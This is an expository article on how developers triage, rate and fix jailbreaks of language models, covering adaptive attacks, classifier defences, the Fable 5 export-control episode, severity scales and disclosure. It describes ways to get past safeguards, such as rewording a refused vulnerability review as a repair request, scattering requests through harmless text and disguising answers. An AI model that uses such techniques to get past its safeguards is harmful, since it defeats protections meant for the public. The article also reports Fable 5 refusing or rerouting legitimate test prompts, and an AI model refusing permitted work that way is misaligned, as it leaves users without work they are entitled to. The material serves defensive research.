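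The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of old attacks, or general search methods with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues used search methods that tried an attack, scored the result and revised the attack, and also ran a contest with more than 500 people. One defence that had let through 2% of a fixed list of attacks let through 96% from the adapted search. Circuit breakers failed every time against an attacker trained on them. In a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human entrants collectively succeeded in all of them.

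A new attack might exploit a new weakness, as in the Go game with the two stones. But when defences only added instructions to the prompt, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with the defence and without it, so the old weakness had apparently survived intact.

The attackers had the advantage of ample computing power, and when attacking filters they could also see the filter's confidence score, which ordinary users usually can't. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail, not how much effort an attacker would need, and they still recommend filters as partial protection against unsophisticated attacks. Judge errors are unlikely to explain the results, because the researchers checked every successful attack by hand.

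### Learning from one example

A patch can do much better if the engineer treats the reported prompt as one example of a wider class. In the main experiment in *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), the researchers started with one successful example of each of six attack strategies, such as ciphers and conversations that escalate gradually. They used a language model to write 1,000 more attacks in the style of each example, aimed at other harmful requests. They then trained a safeguard classifier on these attacks and on harmless prompts.

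Tests of the classifier used new requests with the same strategies as in training, and unseen variants of those strategies. For example, the cipher attacks in training used two kinds of code, and the new variant used Morse. Averaged over three models, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% for the same strategies and by 93.6% for the new variants.

When Peng and colleagues trained the classifier only on repeated copies of the reported examples, 12% of the test attacks still worked, compared with about 1.3% when they used 1,000 generated attacks per strategy. Filters that searched for text patterns did well on the same strategies but lost much more of their effect on the new variants than the classifier did.

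This is good evidence against the second premise, at least for patches of this kind. But all six strategies contributed an example, so the experiment doesn't show how the classifier would handle a seventh strategy. The attackers also didn't adapt to the defence, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew about it and adapted might defeat it.

Refusals of harmless requests rose only a little. Peng and colleagues think this is partly because the harmless prompts in the training data and the test came from the same collection, so the increase would probably be somewhat larger on other harmless requests.

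### Classifiers that look for content

A developer can also design a safeguard to block prohibited content, whatever attack produces it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with plain-language rules that list forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals, and permitted content, such as school chemistry. The researchers use a language model to generate examples of both, add translations, rewordings and known jailbreak techniques, and then train the classifiers on the results.

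One classifier checks the prompt, and a second checks the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway through. A new adversarial suffix may overcome the model's own refusals, but the answer still has to contain the forbidden content, so the second classifier has a chance to catch it.

With classifiers, the model refused more than 95% of held-out attacks, which played no part in making the fix, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate on real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the system by 23.7%.

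Sharma and colleagues also invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got it to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused far more harmless requests than the later version, so combining its result against human attackers with the later version's low refusal rate would be misleading.

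Attackers found ways round this design too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that scatter pieces of a request through harmless text, and others that make the model disguise its answer so that it looks innocent on its own. Disguises often make the answer worse. On difficult science questions, one such attack cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. An attack that gets past a classifier may therefore be less useful than its success rate suggests, though some disguises lower the score much less than others.

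The new system evaluates each answer together with its prompt, which makes disguises easier to detect. A classifier that needs little compute monitors the guarded model's internal activations and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier for a second check. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of these two types of classifier were more independent of each other than the errors of two classifiers that both read text, so each type could catch some of what the other missed.

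In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, red teamers found one serious vulnerability in the system, meaning an attack that got suitably detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. No attack worked on all eight. The older design had 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 on average, but there is about a 12% chance they would find one or none, so some of the improvement may be luck.

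The new system refused 0.05% of real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own figure for the older design is 0.073%, which makes the improvement much smaller.

Whether testing finds a weakness also depends on who does it. Participants in the company's bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in an intermediate version, but outside experts found some with a lot of effort and automated tools.

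Even a perfect classifier would leave the model it guards unchanged. Anyone who got access to the model without its classifiers would encounter the original weakness, so a developer who claims a fix should say whether it applies to the model or to the whole system.

### Training against a learning attacker

OpenAI has tried something like the nine rounds of Go on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained one model to attack others, mainly with prompt injections. The attacker earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task, so they couldn't succeed by refusing everything. With a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow style of attack, so the researchers trained it against many. The run used about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for one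 of OpenAI's recent main models.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on the attacks that GPT-Red produced. The researchers held out the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, one dataset from each area of use, and the whole area of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. When GPT-Red searched for new attacks in scenarios from the 2025 prompt-injection competition described earlier, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. The researchers also replayed the competition's human attacks, and all of them failed.

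The replayed attacks are the weakest of this evidence, because people wrote them for older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's search is more convincing because it could adapt. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's output, and a different attacker might find failures that GPT-Red tends to miss. Holding out agentic coding is a test of whether resistance carries over to new tasks, but most of the attacks still came from GPT-Red.

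GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks that seek harmful content, and the protection may not extend to them. The results given earlier for GPT-5.6 Sol on such jailbreaks are mixed. It did much worse than GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's cyber evaluations, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI say they measured over-refusal but give no figure for it, so their results leave locality largely unknown.

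### Testing whether the weakness is gone

A developer should still rerun the reported prompts, because a patch that fails on those has not worked. They should then try new wordings to see whether the patch covers more than the exact text, and rerun the original attack method to see whether an attacker can find another prompt that works. The attacker should get at least as many attempts as before and be able to adapt to the patch. In the Go study, the original attacker lost every game against the patched program until Tseng and colleagues resumed its training.

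A fix can pass all these tests by blocking one family of attacks without repairing the weakness. Suppose role play, encodings and persuasion all get a model to help with phishing, and the developer bases a fix only on examples of role play. If all three stop working, the fix has probably changed something they all rely on. If only role play stops working, the other two can still get the model to help with phishing, and tests that used only role play would not show this.

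Results can vary greatly between attack families. Xu and colleagues tested several defences on Llama 3 8B, a small 2024 model. The table gives the relative fall in attack success, ν, for three of them. Llama Guard is a safeguard classifier, and Hidden State Guard checks the model's internal activations before it answers.

| Attack method | Llama Guard | Hidden State Guard | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
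| Best-of-N | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| PAIR | 0% | 97% | 76% |
| PAP | 36% | 100% | 96% |
| CodeAttacker (a coding task) | 93% | 100% | 29% |
| MultiJail (other languages) | 72% | 49% | 78% |
| ActorBreaker (several turns) | 52% | 46% | 24% |

Hidden State Guard cut the success rate by at least 97% for 11 of the 13 methods in the full comparison, but by less than half for MultiJail and ActorBreaker. Somebody who happened to leave those two out would have reported an almost complete repair. (Some of the figures rest on few failures. Best-of-N, for example, had succeeded only 11% of the time on the undefended model.)

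Held-out attacks from other families are therefore the most informative test, as long as they worked on the same requests before the fix. An attack that always failed can't show an improvement. There should also be some reason to think the attacks exploited the same weakness. Otherwise, they may still work only because of a second weakness, such as KataGo's tendency to give away stones.

If the developer has several families, they can leave one out when making the fix, test the fix on it, and repeat this for each family. Peng and colleagues' six strategies would suit this design. If a family worked 40% of the time before the fix and fails in all 30 independent attempts afterwards, its success rate is probably below 10%. That would be a real improvement, but a patient attacker could still succeed.

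As with rewording tests, the tester should also include harmless requests in each family's style.

Someone other than the engineers making the fix should keep the held-out attacks. If the engineers see the results, adjust the fix and test it again on the same attacks, they gradually fit the fix to the test. After a few rounds, good results on those attacks are only weak evidence that the fix works on others.

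## Rating findings and choosing a response

Before choosing among these fixes, a developer has to decide how serious the failure is. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about that, and one of the most capable public models went offline for nearly three weeks.

### The Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better than any other at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

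On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The order came in a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The United States had never used these powers to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington.

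The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and described it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to repair the code instead. They then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, working by hand in several steps. Anthropic later added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit the vulnerability, a fact missing from the company's first statement.

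Whether this was a jailbreak depends on how one interprets the request. Somebody who wants a list of vulnerabilities can get one by asking for repairs, and for that person the change is only a rewording. Somebody who wants working code would use the same words to make a different and legitimate request.

### Concern, reply and criticism

Most of what we know about the government's reasoning is second-hand. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that officials thought foreign adversaries could jailbreak the model if researchers in the United States had done so within days. CNAS adds that the administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner", and that the administration acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and withdraw the model.

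This concern is reasonable because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so only the safeguards stop the public from using Mythos 5's abilities. The Amazon report showed that a simple change of request got past those safeguards on easy code. It could not rule out that the same change would also work on hard code, so officials had a minimum estimate of the damage but no maximum.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that weaker models could do the same. In its tests, models including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic also argued that recalling models over findings like this one would stop nearly all new releases by the leading developers.

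These tests are good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. There is also some outside support from an open letter in which dozens of security specialists said that other models, including open ones, could reproduce the results. However, Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the report.

The tests don't settle whether the bypass could have exposed more. To find out, a tester could collect vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 finds and weaker models miss, then ask Fable 5 to repair the code that contains them. Because the two models are the same underneath, any large difference between them would come from the safeguards. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but it does not describe such a test.

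Moussouris made a different objection, that removing the behaviour would make the model worse at defence. A model has to find a flaw to repair it, and defenders need it to explain and test the repair. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that she found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some models may warrant export restrictions, criticised the process instead and asked for clear rules and consistent standards.

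### What the 99% figure shows

Anthropic trained a new safeguard classifier to block the behaviour in the report, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker.

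This is a good result for reliability, one of the three measures borrowed from model editing. The fix also does more than block a string, because Anthropic aimed it at a kind of behaviour rather than particular words.

But Anthropic does not state how many prompts it ran, how much they differed, or how often the technique had worked before. It is also unclear whether the remaining failures are random or come from certain kinds of code that get through every time.

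The figure also doesn't show whether the classifier generalises to other techniques. Many ordinary programming tasks require a model to notice flaws, and if Moussouris is right, some of them will still reveal what the classifier is supposed to block. In a later post, Anthropic lists debugging and fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities among the uses it does not intend to block. The classifier therefore has to distinguish permitted repairs from forbidden ones that look almost the same. Anthropic reports that government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That suggests the tests went beyond the one technique, but Anthropic is the only source for CAISI's opinion.

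As for locality, Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more. Even a small increase could matter because attackers are rare. Suppose, using made-up figures, that one coding request in 100,000 uses the technique to do harm, and that the classifier wrongly flags an extra 0.5% of the others. It would block about 500 extra harmless requests for every harmful one.

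Fable 5 was already cautious before the change. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate it because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. After the model returned, Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

The fallback also makes the fix's benefit hard to see. When the classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request, someone using the reported technique on the reported code loses very little. The new classifier helps mainly if the technique would also have worked on harder code. Otherwise, its clearest benefit was probably helping to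 get the controls lifted.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic deliberately makes its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones slip past. It calls this band of requests the safety margin, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Its three classes of jailbreak depend on how far past the margin an attack gets:

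- A minor jailbreak gets answers to requests inside the margin, or sometimes to ambiguous ones, but not to those that Anthropic most wants to block.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific harmful behaviour.
- A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours.

Anthropic put every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June in the minor class. That rating depends partly on what other companies' models can do. Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find counts as low-risk, and Anthropic allows much of it. Finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss counts as high-risk, and Anthropic tries to block it. The same behaviour can therefore change category without any change to Fable 5.

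The classes are handy for a quick conversation, but they mix harmfulness with breadth. "Minor" describes how harmful the content is, while "narrow" and "universal" describe how many behaviours the attack unblocks. Anthropic writes that narrow harmful jailbreaks are typically of low to moderate severity because their narrowness limits the attacker. That is often true, but the scheme has no obvious place for a jailbreak that works on only one task when that task is catastrophic.

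### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, deals with these questions separately. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A reviewer scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
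- Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack it works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they know it.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets zero.

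The reviewer adds up the scores and converts the total into a level. If capability gain is zero, the reviewer stops scoring and rates the finding CJS-0.

Adding the scores makes sense if each point stands for a multiplication of the risk. Suppose the risk is roughly a product of four factors, one for each axis. Then

log(gain × breadth × ease × availability) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(availability),

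so adding scores amounts to multiplying factors. If an attacker gains nothing, the product is zero however easy the technique is, which is why a separate rule for zero gain is sensible. Anthropic describes the scale only as "logarithmic in spirit", so this is a reading of the draft and not its stated derivation.

The sum can still produce a strange ranking. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4. A public jailbreak that gives slight help with many tasks on the first try might score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A second jailbreak, known only to a trusted reporter, takes an expert many attempts but gets the model to find a critical, unknown flaw in software that half the world's servers run. It might score 4 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 4, yet most people would want it fixed first.

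Anthropic lets reviewers raise the calculated level but not lower it. Suggested reasons for raising it include an output severe enough to require a response on its own, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. Other reasons include a weakness that will take a long time to fix and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with other open findings.

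The floor also makes it somewhat harder for a developer to play down a finding in its own product, but it applies only to the total. A developer that scores its own jailbreaks still chooses the four numbers, and scoring stops if it gives capability gain a zero.

The capability gain from a jailbreak can depend heavily on the date. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of jailbreaking a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used Java logging component Log4j that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. In December 2021, the jailbreak would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same model behavior provides no capability gain and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

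A rating can also rise over time. If a researcher publishes a confidential technique, its discoverability immediately goes from zero to the maximum. Ratings therefore need a date, and somebody has to revise them.

Anthropic does not give a score for the Amazon finding. If every model it tested really could produce the same results, the capability gain would be zero or close to it, and the finding would probably be CJS-0. This is a reasonable way to measure harm, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which proposed the scale while defending its product against a recall. It can also understate harm. If a jailbreak works on ten models and each developer counts the other nine as tools that attackers already have, all ten can rate it zero. The comparison is fair only if it uses what other models will do without a bypass, as Anthropic's first statement about the Amazon finding did.

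In late November 2026, five months after the proposal, Anthropic's page still described the scale as an early draft.

### Why breadth and severity are separate

CNAS proposed its own four axes in June, shortly before Anthropic's, and they overlap a good deal:

| What the axis measures | Anthropic's draft scale | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Harm beyond what attackers can already do | Capability gain | Unlocks |
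| How many requests or tasks the jailbreak works on | Breadth | Universality |
| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponisation | Partly covered by diffusion |
| How many people can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Whether it lasts through long conversations and agent tasks | No separate axis | Depth |

Both rate breadth separately from harm, which makes sense because a broad weakness isn't necessarily a dangerous one. A technique that gets a model to reveal its system prompt may work every time and with any wording, but Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't try to prevent this. The reversal curse is broader than most jailbreaks and endangers hardly anyone. Conversely, one answer that reveals an unknown flaw in a power company's control software could be a disaster even if the prompt never works again.

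Even so, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a practical reason to worry more about universal jailbreaks. It argues that serious help with cyberattacks takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort rises steeply and the model's work gets worse. The argument is persuasive for long operations, but it does not apply where a single answer causes most of the harm, the case Anthropic's discretionary rule is meant to cover.

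"Breadth" on these scales measures how many requests a jailbreak works on, not how well it survives rewording. A string that works on 80 requests has a high breadth score even if it stops working when reworded, and a request that gets a harmful answer in 80 different wordings may have a low one. A rating on either scale therefore can't replace the tests that show which inputs fail.

### Hours to a universal jailbreak

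The British government's AI Security Institute, where Xander Davies's team works, tests leading models for universal jailbreaks, often before release. In April 2026 it found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request the institute tried, and that the institute could not verify OpenAI's final fix.

The institute then tested GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July, over several rounds. After each round, it reported its jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the system. The institute still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round up to the launch, often within hours. Some worked throughout long agent tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without making the model less capable. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak before launch,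 but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, using computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip. To see how useful the best jailbreak would be to an attacker, OpenAI tested it on CyberGym, a benchmark of vulnerability tasks that can take hundreds of tool calls. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%. After OpenAI added further protections, the model solved none with this jailbreak.

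The fall from 10.0% to zero is real. OpenAI blocked the attacks it knew about, as Anthropic did with Amazon's, but the institute's skilled team found new jailbreaks in each round. The fixes may have left a common weakness in place, or the system may have had many separate weaknesses. To tell which, OpenAI would need to check whether the jailbreaks from later rounds already worked on the earliest version, and whether one repair stops several of them.

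Time-to-find is how long one team, with its particular skills, tools and access, took to find the first attack that met its definition of success. It does not measure how many weaknesses the system has.

Access makes a large difference. For GPT-5.6, the institute could read the reasoning of the model that checks for violations, the exact wording of the policy, and the classifiers' labels as they appeared. Ordinary attackers get none of this, so they would probably need longer, although they have months to try and there are more of them.

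Time-to-find also depends on the attacker's tools. In February 2026 the institute published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method for attacking systems whose internals are hidden. As CNAS explains, such systems usually refuse every early attempt, so the attacker can't tell which ones came close. The method distorts the requests so that some pass, uses the share that pass as a score, and raises that score while reducing the distortion. A short time-to-find after February 2026 may therefore reflect better attacks more than weaker safeguards.

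A single time is also a very noisy measurement. If discoveries arrive at random at a constant rate, one success after six hours is compatible with an average of anywhere from 1.6 to 237 hours, at 95% confidence. This model is crude because real experts learn as they go, but it illustrates how uncertain an estimate from one success is. Comparing six hours for GPT-5.5 with "within hours" for GPT-5.6 therefore supports no conclusions.

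Large differences are more informative. In the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier, for certain kinds of malicious request. Davies describes a similar rise, from ten minutes to seven hours. He also found that general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance, and he credits the improvement to deliberate work on safeguards. The institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

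The time also depends on the definition of "universal", which differs between developers and testers. Anthropic stated in June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. CNAS, citing Anthropic's model card, writes that the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agent tasks within days. Both statements can be true if that jailbreak unblocked too few kinds of harmful behaviour to meet Anthropic's definition. Read alone, each gives a very different impression of the safeguards.

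FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, although the institute had found several for GPT-5.6 before launch. FAR.AI tried combinations from a fixed list of techniques and lacked the institute's view of the safeguards, so its failure to find one is weak evidence that a better-equipped team would also fail.

OpenAI's newer GPT-6 models may do better. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is much more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. OpenAI reran the jailbreaks from earlier tests and searched for new ones with its latest automated attackers. The new search is more useful, for the same reason that retesting on held-out attacks is more useful than rerunning the reported prompt.

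### When several developers share a weakness

A researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models also has to decide whom to tell. If only one company learns of the jailbreak and blocks it, the others remain exposed, and attackers who notice the change may try it on their models.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how poorly the present arrangements suit such findings. Among leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic had a definite way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded them from their vulnerability reporting programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

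The existing bounty programmes for biological and chemical risks require a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's forbids participants to discuss even resolved jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's consent, and OpenAI's covers all prompts and findings. It is therefore unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to one company may warn another whose model has the same weakness. Developers also grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished rules, and they have a reason to give low grades because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing.

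Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing and covers only one kind of harm.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to allow reports to governments and other affected companies, publish their grading rules, and accept reports all year round. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each report by a common standard and notify all affected developers at the same time. The researcher would stay silent for a limited period while the developers worked on fixes, and could then publish.

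Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this job for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process. The tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to take part.

CNAS would give the work to two government agencies, CAISI and the National Security Agency. They would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test them on models across the industry, judge the severity, and decide what to make public. This would have helped in June, when officials had to act on a report whose breadth and severity nobody had independently verified. A government body could also see classified information about attackers. But researchers and companies may hesitate to report to an agency that can take a product off the market,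 and an independent body could more easily serve developers in other countries. A government body and an independent clearinghouse could both operate, with the clearinghouse passing the most serious cases to the government.

(Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and would probably benefit from a larger role for outside testers. That is no reason to doubt the descriptions of the programmes, which anybody can check.)

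Coordination may be harder than with ordinary software. Companies that use the same faulty component can all install one corrected version, but developers whose models share a weakness each have to retrain their own model or classifier, and a fix that works for one may do little for another. Google has argued that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for such problems because they need long-term work across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The experiments on rapid response support them for known strategies, but not for attackers who adapt. A fixed embargo could therefore end before every developer has a good fix, so the clearinghouse might have to let researchers describe the weakness while withholding the prompts.

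### A triage sequence

The following sequence is a synthesis of the tests and proposals described so far, and not a published standard.

1. **Reproduce.** Run the exact prompt at least 20 times with the settings that users get, leaving out the run that led to the report. A person should read the responses that the judge flags.
2. **Reword.** Write down a description of the set *V*, draw about 50 rewordings from it, and run each one. Include the plain request for comparison.
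3. **Change the request.** Attach whatever the attacker added to other requests, on related and unrelated subjects. If the prompt came from a search or a repeatable method, run that again from the start.
4. **Try other models.** Run the prompt on them both with and without the attack. If the attack makes the difference, their developers need to know. If weaker models answer the plain request anyway, the capability gain is small.
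5. **Look for a cause.** Check which layer let the response through, try other attack families on the same requests, and examine the model's internals if possible.
6. **Rate the harm.** Score capability gain, breadth, ease and discoverability, note whether the attack lasts through long tasks, and date the rating. Somebody outside the team responsible for the safeguards should do this.
7. **Choose how broad the fix should be.** Match it to the failure region found in steps 2 to 5.
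8. **Retest on held-out attacks.** Include new rewordings, a fresh run of the original method, other attack families, and harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

Rating harm is the sixth step because a proper rating depends on the earlier results, but someone should make a rough estimate within the first hour. If a report describes a working exploit for hospital equipment, the team can't delay its response until it has tested 50 rewordings of the prompt. Not every report needs all eight steps. If a trivial failure doesn't recur in 20 runs, recording it and watching for similar reports is usually enough.

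The breadth of a failure determines how broad the fix has to be, while its harm determines how soon the fix is needed and how many false refusals are justified.

### Findings A and B again

In the earlier example, Finding A was easy to reproduce but hardly ever survived rewording, while Finding B was hard to reproduce but often did. Those results cover the first two steps, and the right response still depends on the harm:

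| | Little harm | Grave harm |
|---|---|---|
| Finding A | Record it, and block the prompt if that costs nothing | Block the prompt the same day, then rerun the method that produced it |
| Finding B | Add examples to the next round of training | Restrict the whole class of requests for now, warn other affected developers, and build a broad fix |

The third step could change the assessment of A. Suppose the prompt includes a suffix that also works on 80 of 100 other requests. The wording is as fragile as before, but the attack is universal, so a single copy is enough to misuse the model in many ways. If fresh searches keep producing new strings, the engineer has to treat the search method as the finding.

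If A's suffix works on nothing else and the searches find nothing new, blocking the prompt and its near-copies may be the only fix needed.

Someone who tries B's reported prompt 20 times has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, so B is more urgent than it looks from the prompt's success rate of about one in five. Fixing B requires either training on varied examples or a classifier for the content, and both take time to build and test.

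In the meantime, a developer can restrict the whole class of requests or send it to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with requests that Fable 5's classifiers block. This annoys users with harmless requests from the first day, so it is justified only when the harm is grave and the weaker model does not provide the same help.

A quick narrow patch is the right first step when a dangerous prompt works reliably or is already circulating, and blocking it affects almost nobody else. It can also be right for B if one of B's many prompts has spread widely, because most people who copy a prompt will not rewrite it. The block will delay them, but not somebody who understands how the prompt works.

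The developer should save a copy of the unpatched system before applying the block, so that engineers can still study the weakness. The developer should also keep the report open and assign the remaining steps to a named person, with a due date. Otherwise, once the block has stopped the original prompt and the complaints about it, nobody will test reworded versions.
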